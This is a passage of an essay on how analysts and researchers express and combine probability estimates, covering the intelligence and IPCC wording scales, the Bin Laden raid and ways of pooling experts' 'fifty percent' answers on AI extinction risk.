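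The British yardstick has no phrase for exactly 50 percent, so an analyst who believes in an even chance has to choose a phrase for a higher or lower probability. This may discourage analysts from avoiding a judgment by saying "fifty-fifty", but it leaves them no standard way to report a well-supported even chance, such as a tossed coin landing heads.

Only the IPCC expressly tells its authors not to choose the middle phrase just because they don't know the answer (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*). Under the guidance, authors who lack knowledge should instead describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only that, without a probability.

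The European Food Safety Authority goes further and has a separate category for not knowing. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) lists eight ways the authority's scientists may express uncertainty. One is an "inconclusive assessment", which is distinct from both a precise and an approximate probability.

ICD 203 has no such category. It tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Analysts who have to give a likelihood despite knowing very little can show how little they know only through a separate confidence rating.

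### Confidence as a second rating

The second rating is analytic confidence, which describes how good the basis for a probability is. American analysts judge it by the quantity and quality of their sources, the logic of the argument and their understanding of the topic. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. The IPCC rates confidence on five levels, from very low to very high.

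A single sentence can carry both ratings:

- "We have high confidence that there is a roughly even chance of this coin landing heads."
- "We have low confidence that there is a roughly even chance of the minister resigning by June."

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report also used a coin toss to show that one can be highly confident that something is about as likely as not. The format can mislead hurried readers, who may take "low confidence" in the minister example to mean that the minister will probably stay, when it means that the analyst has little evidence either way.

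Senior officials found it confusing when a sentence gave both a likelihood and a confidence level, according to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) now forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence. An American analyst would have to write: "There is a roughly even chance that the minister will resign by June. We have low confidence in this assessment because it relies on one source."

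The IPCC's fourth assessment defined "very high confidence" as at least a nine in ten chance of being correct, which made confidence look like another probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues later dropped the numbers and told authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

Writers can also leave out the likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* cites an American intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, in which analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran would not be able to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. "Will not" implies certainty about a future event, so readers couldn't tell whether the analysts saw a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance of being wrong.

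It's also unclear what confidence measures. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, observe that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define it. The National Intelligence University paper found that analysts thought mainly about the quality of their sources, but some also considered their assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. The UK government adds that a confidence statement can explain how easily a judgment might change, which is close to what philosophers call resilience. An estimate based on poor sources may be unlikely to change if better ones can't be obtained.

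### How readers interpret the phrases

A table of phrases only helps if readers look at it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from American intelligence reports, including a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats and measured how much the participants' ranges overlapped with the official ones.

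| Format | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| Words only | 32% |
| Link to the full table | 39% |
| Numbers appear when the mouse is over the phrase | 40% |
| Numbers in brackets after the phrase | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link to the table clicked on it, and even those who did improved only to 44 percent.

None of the eight sentences contained "roughly even chance", but Wintle and colleagues also asked 809 people what that phrase meant to them on its own. Their answers matched the official range almost exactly but were slightly wider. Readers seem to understand the phrase well as a number, but a writer may use it without having a number in mind.

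Readers also say "fifty" when the writer has said something else. Mandel and Irwin had 1,202 people in Canada and the United States read a made-up intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Everyone first saw NATO's table of probability phrases, though some saw it without the numbers. The forecast then described an outcome as "likely" or "unlikely", gave the matching NATO range (60 to 90 percent or 10 to 40 percent), or gave both. People then used a slider to mark the probability they thought the analyst had in mind.

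| | Words only | Words and numbers | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate within NATO's range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Best estimate of exactly 50 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| Best estimate of 49 to 51 | 37.2% | 9.0% | 5.8% |

The first row covers only people who had seen the numbers in NATO's table. With words alone, the median answer was about 50 for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though people had seen the table moments earlier. Adding words to the numbers gave no advantage over numbers alone.

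The people who answered 50 didn't seem to have a wide range in mind. Their lowest and highest estimates were 27 points apart on average, compared with 33 points for everyone else. In the group that saw only words, 11 percent gave a best estimate of about 50 and left no gap between their lowest and highest estimates, compared with 0.3 percent in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people can't turn a phrase like "likely" into a number, a difficulty that was unrelated to their skill at maths.

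A simpler explanation may be the wording of the forecast, which said that *half* of the civilians would survive, or that half would die. Some people may have reported that half instead of the probability, which would explain why their lowest and highest figures were the same. People who saw "60% – 90%" had obvious numbers to report instead. The experiment is therefore better evidence that readers need numbers than that words produce a fifty-fifty blip.

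### The search for Bin Laden

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Analysts had found the compound by following a man they suspected was his courier. The evidence also fit a drug dealer or some other rich recluse.

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on published accounts to describe a key meeting in March 2011 about whether Bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad. The CIA officer who led the search put the chance as high as 95 percent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director of intelligence, put it at 60 percent. Most people put it at about 80 percent, and some as low as 40 or 30. The lowest figure came from a "Red Team" assigned to argue against the evidence.

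These people had seen the same evidence. Morell thought their differences came from past experience. He had taken part in the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons nine years earlier, which had made him wary of reading too much into partial information.

Obama told the meeting, "This is 50-50. Look guys, this is a flip of the coin." He later complained that his advisers had given him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

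If the president meant a probability of 50 percent, his estimate was well below those of most of his advisers. The four estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent average 69 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the Red Team, which had instructions to be sceptical, and perhaps to the head of the search, who may have been too invested in it. Leaving out both gives 70 percent. Counting each person separately would probably give a higher average, because most said about 80 percent. In a radio interview published by WUSF (2014), Friedman said the president had in effect given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

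Friedman and Zeckhauser offer two explanations for this. The first is that people often default to fifty-fifty when a question is complicated. They cite research in which intelligence estimates that gave even odds were especially inaccurate. The second is that people shade probabilities out of caution. Someone who hopes to have found Bin Laden may lower the figure to avoid disappointment, while someone who fears an attack may raise it to avoid being caught unprepared. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that caution should affect the decision, not the estimate. A president can refuse to risk a raid at 70 percent without lowering the estimate to 50. Similarly, an AI researcher who believes the risk is 20 percent can demand strong precautions without raising the estimate to 50.

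Obama may not have meant "fifty-fifty" as a probability. *The Point Of Probabilities*, published on the economist John Kay's website, argues that he was acknowledging that he had to decide without knowing whether Bin Laden was there. In a later interview with 60 Minutes, quoted in TIME's *Obama on the bin Laden Mission*, he called it "a 55/45 situation", which sounds like an estimate, but added that they couldn't say definitively that Bin Laden was there, which sounds like an admission that they didn't know. After roughly 40 intelligence reviews, people still disagree about what "fifty-fifty" meant.

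Bin Laden was there, but a single outcome can't show that 69 percent was a better estimate than 50.

### What the president needed besides a number

"Fifty-fifty" also left out whether it was worth waiting for more evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the most useful confidence statement would answer this question by describing an estimate's "responsiveness", meaning how far it might move within a given time as new information comes in. They imagine three briefings that each give a 70 percent chance that Bin Laden is in the compound.

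| Situation | Where the estimate may stand in a month |
|---|---|
| Analysts have run out of ways to learn more | 60, 70 or 80%, each equally likely |
| Some new information is coming | 80% (3 in 4 chance), 50% (1 in 5) or 0% (1 in 20) |
| Decisive information may be coming | 70% (1 in 2 chance), 100% (35 in 100) or 0% (15 in 100) |

The future estimates average 70 percent in every row, as a coherent forecaster's should. But waiting a month would achieve little in the first situation and might settle the question in the last. Delay was also risky, because Bin Laden might notice that someone was watching him. The president couldn't have learned from a "low confidence" rating which situation he was in. By April 2011 analysts may have had only low or medium confidence in their estimates but almost no way left to improve them.

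Friedman and Zeckhauser also argue that for a choice made now, a range is equivalent to its midpoint, so "between 40 and 80 percent" amounts to "60 percent". This is the precise Bayesian view, which defenders of imprecise probabilities would reject. But Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that "between 0 and 100 percent" and "50 percent" may mean different things to someone who can wait, since the wide range suggests looking for more information.

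### A two-part statement about AI

These rules can improve a bare claim like "There's a fifty percent chance that AI ends in catastrophe." Suppose its author has a real credence of about 50 percent and means extinction by the middle of the century. Following the American rules, with numbers in brackets and a note on responsiveness, she might write:

> There is a roughly even chance (45–55 percent) that AI systems will kill every human being by the end of 2050, assuming governments place no new limits on AI development. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on disputed arguments and on tests of much weaker systems. Alignment research over the next two years could move our estimate as low as 25 percent or as high as 75 percent.

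Someone who has no idea would instead have to write something like "It is possible that AI systems will kill every human being by the end of 2050, but we cannot estimate how likely this is." Someone with a wide range could write that the chance is "between 10 and 90 percent". She shouldn't write "roughly even chance (45–55 percent)", because readers might mistake the numbers in brackets, which only define the phrase, for her range. Mandel and Irwin warn that people can easily confuse the two.

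Under the IPCC's rules, authors would probably omit the fifty percent figure. Because the evidence about extinction by AI is limited and experts disagree widely, they would write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no likelihood. This prevents false precision, but it treats a danger that specialists put at 50 percent the same as one they put anywhere from one in a million to one in ten. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves stress that unlikely outcomes can matter a great deal if they are severe or irreversible. The American form seems more useful for AI, as long as the author really has a number in mind.

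Someone who says "fifty" by default can also write "a roughly even chance" and "low confidence", and the result will look just like a considered estimate. Intelligence agencies have programmes for reviewing their reports, but nobody reviews a researcher's post on X. Stating likelihood and confidence separately also doesn't make the forecast any easier to check.

Readers may also take "low confidence" as a reason to lower the number, but weak evidence for a 50 percent risk means that the right figure could be higher or lower. A newspaper that can turn "within the next decade" into "by 2030" can also easily quote the 50 percent figure and leave out the sentence about confidence.

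Kent's original problem remains when a group writes the statement. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to write down their own assessments before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. A panel of AI researchers whose estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent could agree to write "a roughly even chance, with low confidence" even if none of them believed the chance was close to 50 percent.

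## Combining fifty percent answers with other experts' estimates

Researchers who disagree about AI don't have to agree on wording, because anyone who has their numerical estimates can combine them into a single figure. Statisticians call this pooling, and it works well on questions that resolve quickly. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the first resolved questions from its 2022 tournament, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's.

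Answers of fifty percent affect the combined estimate much more under some pooling rules than others. Suppose five experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 2, 5, 10, 50 and 50 percent, and nobody has asked the last two what they mean by fifty percent.

### Three kinds of average

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of experts:

mean = (2 + 5 + 10 + 50 + 50) / 5 = 23.4 percent.

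This is a sensible figure for someone who thinks that one of the five is right but has no idea which. It suits experts who have all seen the same evidence and read it differently, but it works less well for experts with separate evidence, because a mean can't fall outside the range of their answers. If two doctors independently become 97 and 96 percent sure that a dosage is correct, a patient should be more confident than either of them, but the mean is 96.5 percent. Satopää and Ungar (2015) make the general point that a weighted average doesn't behave as if it collects the forecasters' information.

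The median is the middle answer, here 10 percent. It has much the same weakness when experts hold separate evidence, but it is less sensitive to extreme answers. If the two highest answers had been 99 percent, the median would still be 10 percent.

The geometric mean of odds takes three steps. First, convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 1/49, 1/19, 1/9, 1 and 1. Then multiply the odds together and take the fifth root, because there are five experts:

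pooled odds = (1/49 × 1/19 × 1/9 × 1 × 1)^(1/5) = (1/8,379)^(1/5) ≈ 1/6.09.

Converting back to a probability gives 1/7.09, or 14.1 percent. The average of the five log odds (−3.89, −2.94, −2.20, 0 and 0) is −1.81, which converts to the same probability.

If the most optimistic expert had answered one in 500,000 instead of 2 percent, the geometric mean would have fallen from 14.1 to 2.5 percent, because those two answers are very far apart on a log odds scale. The arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 23.4 to 23.0 percent. The choice of mean matters for AI because some forecasters do give figures as low as one in a million. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other answers.

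Leaving out the two fifty percent answers lowers the mean to 5.7 percent, the median to 5 percent and the geometric mean of odds to 4.7 percent. The three averages differed widely when all five experts were included and are now close together, so most of the difference came from how each one treats the fifty percent answers.

### Pushing the average outwards

Forecasting researchers have found that averages of probabilities are often too cautious, and that moving them towards 0 or 100 percent makes them more accurate. They call this extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

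adjusted p = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

which multiplies the log odds by a. If a is 1, nothing changes, and if a is larger, the probability moves away from 50 percent.

One of their two reasons is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. If the best possible estimate is 99 percent, a forecaster can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many, so random errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards the middle.

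The other reason, which affects the median too, is that people who know they lack some of the evidence give estimates closer to 50 percent. Suppose a forecaster's evidence points to 10 percent, but she halves her log odds to allow for what she may have missed, and so says 25 percent. Setting a to 2 would recover the 10. Baron and colleagues don't consider her caution a mistake, since it may make her better calibrated. But if everyone in a group says 60 percent based on different evidence, someone who knew all of it could be much more confident than that.

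They tested this on 80 questions, each with two possible answers, from the first year of the geopolitical forecasting tournament that also produced the data on rounding. For forecasters who rated themselves relatively expert on a question, the best value of a was 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median. Less expert forecasters' estimates needed more adjustment, 3.08 and 2.34, presumably because those forecasters thought they were missing more information. Extremizing the experts' mean lowered its Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. That probably overstates the improvement a little, because the researchers chose a to fit the same questions they scored.

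*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) introduced a related rule that works with log odds and has one adjustable parameter. It did better than several widely used rules at combining the forecasts that over 1,300 experts made about 69 geopolitical events.

Applying the experts' *a* of 2.43 to the five AI estimates turns the mean of 23.4 percent into 5.3 percent. This is hard to justify. If forecasters know they already have all the available information, *a* should be 1, and AI researchers mostly read the same papers and hear the same arguments. Staff at AI companies know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, so *a* might be somewhat higher than 1. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also objects that *a* is another number the analyst has to choose. Election forecasters can tune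 it on past elections, but there is no such record for extinction.

Even the direction of the adjustment is in doubt. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that extremizing should move an average away from the base rate, not away from one half. Suppose everyone would have given AI extinction a 5 percent chance before seeing any specific evidence. A mean of 23.4 percent then suggests that the evidence points towards danger, so extremizing should raise it. With the same factor of 2.43, the result is 79 percent, compared with 5.3 percent when extremizing away from one half. The paper also found that averages sometimes need to become less extreme. Its method made them less extreme in 18 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the data set. This happened more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate, as these five do if the base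 rate is 5 percent.

### Multiplying the odds

Philosophers have proposed a bolder rule for a person who learns other people's credences. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, suggest multiplying everyone's odds together without taking a root:

pooled odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ.

For the two doctors, multiplying odds of about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1 gives about 768 to 1, a probability of more than 99.8 percent. Bayes' theorem would give the same result under two conditions. The doctors' evidence must be independent once we know whether the dosage is right, and a report of 50 percent must be equally likely whether the dosage is right or wrong, so that it is evidence for neither. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes a setting in which the rule effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

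The five AI experts' odds multiply to 1/8,379, a probability of about 0.012 percent. Leaving out the two fifty percent answers doesn't change this product, because each has odds of 1 and log odds of zero. It does change the geometric mean, which then divides the same total log odds by three instead of five.

A pooled figure of 0.012 percent is more than 150 times lower than the most optimistic expert's estimate. That would be reasonable if each of the three lower estimates came from separate, strong evidence of safety. But the experts who say 2, 5 and 10 percent may all be relying on the same observation, that earlier technologies didn't destroy the world, in which case multiplying their odds counts it three times.

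A shared starting point causes even more trouble. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of friends in southern California who each estimate the chance of sun on Saturday. It is sunny there 80 percent of the time, so a friend who says 80 has reported no news about Saturday. To correct for this, one divides out the shared starting odds so that they count only once:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ) / (starting odds)^(n − 1).

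If the five AI experts all started from 5 percent, or odds of 1/19, the expert who still says 5 percent adds no evidence. Each expert who says 50 percent has apparently found evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 19, and the pooled probability is 94 percent. Without the 50 percent answers, it would be 4.1 percent. So the rule gives either 0.012 percent or 94 percent for the same five answers, depending on where the experts started. An answer of 50 percent leaves the pooled probability unchanged only if they started at 50 percent.

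The correction still assumes that everything the experts learned after the starting point was independent. More realistically, experts study the same evidence but make separate mistakes in reading it. For example, two meteorologists look at the same data. Each is 75 percent sure that the data imply a 60 percent chance of rain, and otherwise thinks they imply 40 percent, so each says 55. When they discover that they agree, they can become 90 percent sure of their reading, but this raises the chance of rain only to 58 percent. Multiplying their odds directly would have given almost 60 percent, and with more meteorologists the result would have been far higher than any of them considers possible. AI researchers who share a literature are more like these meteorologists than like the two doctors.

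Easwaran and colleagues offer their rule as a heuristic, and they suggest giving each person's odds an exponent below 1 when opinions overlap. If five people's opinions are worth only three independent ones, each exponent is 3/5, which gives 0.44 percent for the AI experts. If the five are worth only one, each exponent is 1/5, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds and gives 14.1 percent. The geometric mean therefore suits a group with roughly one person's worth of evidence in total, and plain multiplication suits a group with no overlap. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula can handle correlated opinions in general.

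| Rule | All five experts | Without the fifties | If each fifty means 10–90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.4% | 5.7% | 7.4–39.4% |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 14.1% | 4.7% | 6.4–28.3% |
| Mean, extremized (a = 2.43) | 5.3% | 0.11% | 0.21–26% |
| Multiplied odds | 0.012% | 0.012% | 0.00015–0.96% |

The last column shows what happens when both experts who said "fifty" really meant 10 percent, and when both meant 90.

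### Votes and abstentions

If an expert says "fifty percent" because she believes extinction is as likely as survival, she thinks her colleagues' estimates of 2 and 5 percent are far too low, and the pooled figure should rise to reflect this. If she says it because she has no idea, she is abstaining. When a committee member abstains, the committee counts only the votes cast. Including the expert's answer in the mean is almost exactly like recording half a vote for each side, because it enters 0.5 for someone who gave no estimate.

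The median and the geometric mean also give weight to both kinds of fifty. The median treats the two fifties as two people on the high side, which is why it drops from 10 to 5 without them. Multiplying odds from an even starting point makes the opposite mistake by ignoring both. Suppose a physicist has tested a coin for a week and reports that it is fair, and a friend suspects from a glance that the chance of heads on the next toss is one in a thousand. The friend should move a long way towards the physicist's estimate. Under the multiplication rule he stays at one in a thousand, because a fifty has no effect on the result, whether it comes from evidence or ignorance.

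Someone pooling old survey answers can't distinguish a considered estimate of 50 percent from an "I don't know" by the number alone, whatever formula they use. They therefore have to choose how to treat the fifties, and each choice has its own bias.

Keeping all the fifty percent answers pulls the pooled estimate towards 50 percent. In this example that makes the danger look greater, because everyone else gave a low number. If the others had said 90, 95 and 98 percent, two answers of 50 percent that meant "I don't know" would lower the mean from 94.3 to 76.6 percent and make the danger look smaller.

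Dropping every fifty percent answer is worse, because it may discard sincere estimates. Few specialists give high figures, so those who say 50 and mean it are among the most worried people in a typical survey. If both experts in the example meant it, dropping them lowers the mean from 23.4 to 5.7 percent and removes the only two people who think catastrophe is a serious prospect. If only one meant it, the right mean is 16.8 percent, which keeps that expert's answer and drops the other's. Experts would also soon learn to answer 51 to avoid being excluded.

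The redistribution method of Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, which moves only the excess fifties to other numbers, is better for a survey with hundreds of answers, but it is useless for this panel of five. Because nobody said 40 or 60, it would classify both fifties as excess and spread them over 2, 5 and 10, which leaves the mean at 5.7. Even in a large survey, the method works only if the people who say fifty because they have no idea resemble those who give an estimate. That could easily fail for AI, where the people with no idea may be researchers who have never studied the safety arguments, and nobody knows which way they would lean if they did.

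One could instead replace each fifty with a range. If both stand for 10 to 90 percent, the mean runs from 7.4 to 39.4. This shows how much the fifties leave open, and it is the right treatment for an expert who really holds a credal set of that width. But it would be wrong for an expert with a firm credence of 50, and too narrow for one with no idea, who has no basis for ruling out the values outside it. The median stays at 10 throughout, but only because both experts remain at or above 10 for every value in the range.

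A person who can estimate how common abstentions are could average over the possibilities. Suppose each fifty independently has a one in three chance of meaning "I don't know", roughly the share that disappeared when people in the Dutch health survey answered on a line. Then there is a 4 in 9 chance that both experts meant it, a 4 in 9 chance that one did and a 1 in 9 chance that neither did. Weighting the three means accordingly gives

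4/9 × 23.4 + 4/9 × 16.8 + 1/9 × 5.7 ≈ 18.5 percent.

This seems the most defensible single figure, but the one in three comes from Dutch people's answers about flu and heart disease, so it is little more than a placeholder until someone runs the experiment on AI researchers.

An abstention can also be informative. If someone has studied AI for ten years and still has no idea whether it will kill everyone, a colleague who is 98 percent sure that it won't has a reason to be less confident, even though the abstention isn't evidence for either outcome. So it is better to report abstentions than to hide them in an average or delete them. A survey could state that three experts gave a mean of 5.7 percent and two said "fifty", and give the pooled figure with and without those two.

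New surveys can avoid most of the problem by asking more questions. Baron and colleagues suggest splitting the probability question into three: whether the event will happen, how likely you are to be right, and how likely you would be to be right if you had all the available information. They propose this to measure how much people hold back from extreme estimates, but it should also help explain answers of fifty percent. An expert who thinks the outcome depends on future chance events would answer about 50 to both of the last two questions. One who hasn't studied the subject might say 50 and then 90. Answers to the third question will be noisier, as Baron and colleagues point out, because people have to guess how much they don't know.

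### Estimates that already include other people's

Experts often adjust their estimates after hearing what their colleagues think. This may be wise for each of them, but anyone who then pools the estimates will count some opinions twice.

Easwaran and colleagues show how people who combine estimates by multiplying odds can count the same evidence twice. Suppose one person has a credence of 80 percent and two others have 60 percent each. If the first person learns both of their estimates, she moves to 90 percent. But if the other two have already compared notes, each has moved to 69 percent, and treating those as separate evidence takes her to 95 percent, as if four people had each told her 60 percent. Giving each 69 percent estimate half the usual weight brings her back to 90 percent, but she can make that correction only if she knows that they talked.

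Deference can distort averages too. Suppose one of the two AI experts who said "fifty" had deferred to the panel and reported its average of 23.4 percent instead. The mean of the five answers would fall to 18.1 percent, even though nobody had learned anything about AI, because the other four experts' opinions would count twice, once directly and once through the colleague who deferred to them. If all five experts adjusted fully to 23.4, the mean would return to 23.4, but the median would rise from 10 to 23.4, and anyone who saw the five identical answers would think the experts had reached a consensus independently.

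If people average their credence with that of each colleague they meet, the result depends on the order of the meetings. Someone with a credence of 30 percent who meets a colleague at 50 and then another at 80 moves to 40 and then to 60. Meeting them in the opposite order moves the same person to 55 and then to 52.5. The last colleague always has the most influence, so two researchers who start with the same views and meet the same colleagues could report different p(doom)s.

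Geoffrey Hinton has given two figures for existential risk, which are usually explained as his independent estimate and a lower one adjusted towards the views of more optimistic colleagues. A survey that averaged the lower figure with those colleagues' answers would count their optimism twice. The independent figure is therefore better for pooling, although the adjusted one better reflects what Hinton thinks all things considered. Surveys of AI experts should ask for the independent estimate first, then the adjusted one, and label each.

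Participants in the 2022 tournament were hardly independent, since they spent months trying to persuade one another. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters were also a small social group who had discussed forecasts with each other a great deal. Their 88 answers on AI extinction probably contain much less independent evidence than answers from 88 strangers would.

### Weighting by track record

Every calculation so far has given the five experts equal weight. If some of them are better forecasters, it would make sense to give them more:

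weighted mean = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that weighted averaging, unlike simple averaging, requires data on past performance. No one has a record of forecasting extinctions, so the obvious substitute is a record of forecasting AI.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was more than most forecasters expected, but AI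 had reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that AI had found to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

Superforecasters also gave lower probabilities than experts on the tournament's resolved questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI actually made on four benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6 percent. For an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3 percent and experts gave 8.6 percent.

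Forecasters haven't always underestimated progress. In the same tournament, both groups expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one survey's median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 percent, very close to the result of 40.7 percent, though the median was 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Todd also credits most forecasters with correctly expecting little effect on GDP and employment so far.

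Still, suppose superforecasters have been too slow about AI and the tournament's experts should get more weight. The median estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. With equal weights, these average 1.7 percent. Weighting the experts more heavily, in the ratio 24.6 to 9.7, raises the average to 2.3 percent. This change is small compared with the effect of keeping or dropping two fifty percent answers in the panel of five.

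The record also bears on catastrophe only indirectly, because it concerns how fast AI improves, not whether people can control it. A forecaster who expected slow progress and easy control may have been wrong only about the progress. When superforecasters in the tournament assumed that AI able to replace human workers would exist by 2070, which largely removes any disagreement about speed, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1 percent. This suggests that correcting only their underestimate of AI progress would leave their estimate far below fifty percent.

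Faster progress matters because it leaves less time for alignment research, and forecasters who foresaw it may understand AI better in other ways. But the people with the best record on speed in Todd's review include the heads of AI companies, and few people would give them the most weight on whether their own products are dangerous. Todd also rates *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, as one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. That is a good reason to listen to its writers about the pace of AI, but giving their views on extinction the same weight would require evidence that skill at forecasting AI progress carries over to forecasting extinction.

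When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on all the questions resolved so far with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were close to zero. Hadshar reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median of 0.088 percent for AI extinction by 2100, and the top five experts gave a median of 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for experts as a whole. Weighting by this skill would therefore lower the pooled estimate, while weighting by success on AI benchmarks would raise it. But superforecasters beat the experts at predicting forecasts only because they were better at predicting one another's.

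AI models may soon allow a better test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines as the questions become less ordinary. A model can answer thousands of questions, from next month's elections to rare events decades away, more cheaply than any human panel could. If its accuracy fell steadily as the questions became stranger, that would suggest roughly how much weight to put on a good record on elections or benchmarks when forecasting extinction.

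## Acting on a fifty percent estimate

People usually pool estimates because they have something to decide. Suppose a government is considering a precaution against an AI catastrophe, such as compulsory safety tests for new models. The precaution costs C, the catastrophe would cost L, and the precaution removes a share r of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe without the precaution is p, taking it lowers the expected loss by r × p × L. It is therefore worth its cost when

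p > C / (rL).

Suppose the catastrophe would be a loss of 100 units and the precaution would remove a fifth of the risk, so that rL is 20. If taking the precaution means losing 1 unit, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. Ana, whose credence is exactly 50 percent, favours the precaution. So does Clara, who says "fifty" but means anything from 10 to 90 percent, because even her lowest figure is above 5 percent. A minister deciding whether to take this precaution doesn't need to know which of them gave the estimate.

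If the precaution costs 12 units, the threshold rises to 60 percent. Ana now opposes it, since at 50 percent it would save 10 units on average and cost 12. Clara's range includes figures on both sides of the threshold, so it doesn't determine whether she should take the precaution.

Someone who says "fifty" because they have no idea hasn't given a figure to compare with either threshold. If they can't rule out anything from 0 to 100 percent, even the cheap precaution might be a waste. Someone who chose the number as a warning hasn't given an estimate either, so the minister will have to get one from somebody else.

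The threshold depends just as much on how well the precaution works. If it removed a tenth of the risk instead of a fifth, the thresholds would double to 10 and 120 percent, and the expensive version wouldn't be worth buying even if catastrophe were certain. Experts who argue over whether p is 40 or 60 percent may therefore be arguing about a number that matters less than the precaution's effectiveness.

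### Choosing with a split range

Clara can work out the expected loss from each option at both ends of her range. If she takes the 12-unit precaution, she loses those 12 units and still faces four fifths of the risk.

| Expected loss | If the chance is 10% | If the chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 20 | 84 |
| Do without it | 10 | 90 |

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for cases like this. Under maximality, Clara may choose any option unless some other option is better on every probability in her range. Neither taking the precaution nor leaving it is better on all of them, so she may do either. The obvious objection is that the rule doesn't help her when she most needs it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jon Williamson thinks this leads to paralysis, while defenders of ranges reply that a range is supposed to represent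 being unable to compare some options. That is a fair defence of Clara's state of mind, but the minister still has to decide what to do.

E-admissibility is stricter because it permits an option only if at least one member of the committee considers it best. The two rules always agree when there are only two options (Troffaes 2018, *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*), so Clara may again do either.

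Maximality and E-admissibility can give different results when there is a third option. Suppose a weaker precaution costs 7 units and removes a tenth of the risk. Maximality permits it, since neither of the other options beats it at both ends of Clara's range. But no member of her committee thinks it is the best of the three, so E-admissibility excludes it. This seems right, because Clara could toss a fair coin between the full precaution and doing nothing. That would also remove a tenth of the risk on average, at an average cost of 6 units.

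E-admissibility can also exclude sensible compromises. In an example from Troffaes, a coin's chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28 and 70 percent. A person can choose 4 units for heads and nothing for tails, nothing for heads and 4 for tails, 3 for heads and 2 for tails, or 2.35 either way. Whatever the coin's true chance of heads, one of the first three options has a higher expected value than 2.35. E-admissibility therefore rules out the safe payment, although a cautious person who doesn't know the coin's bias might well want it.

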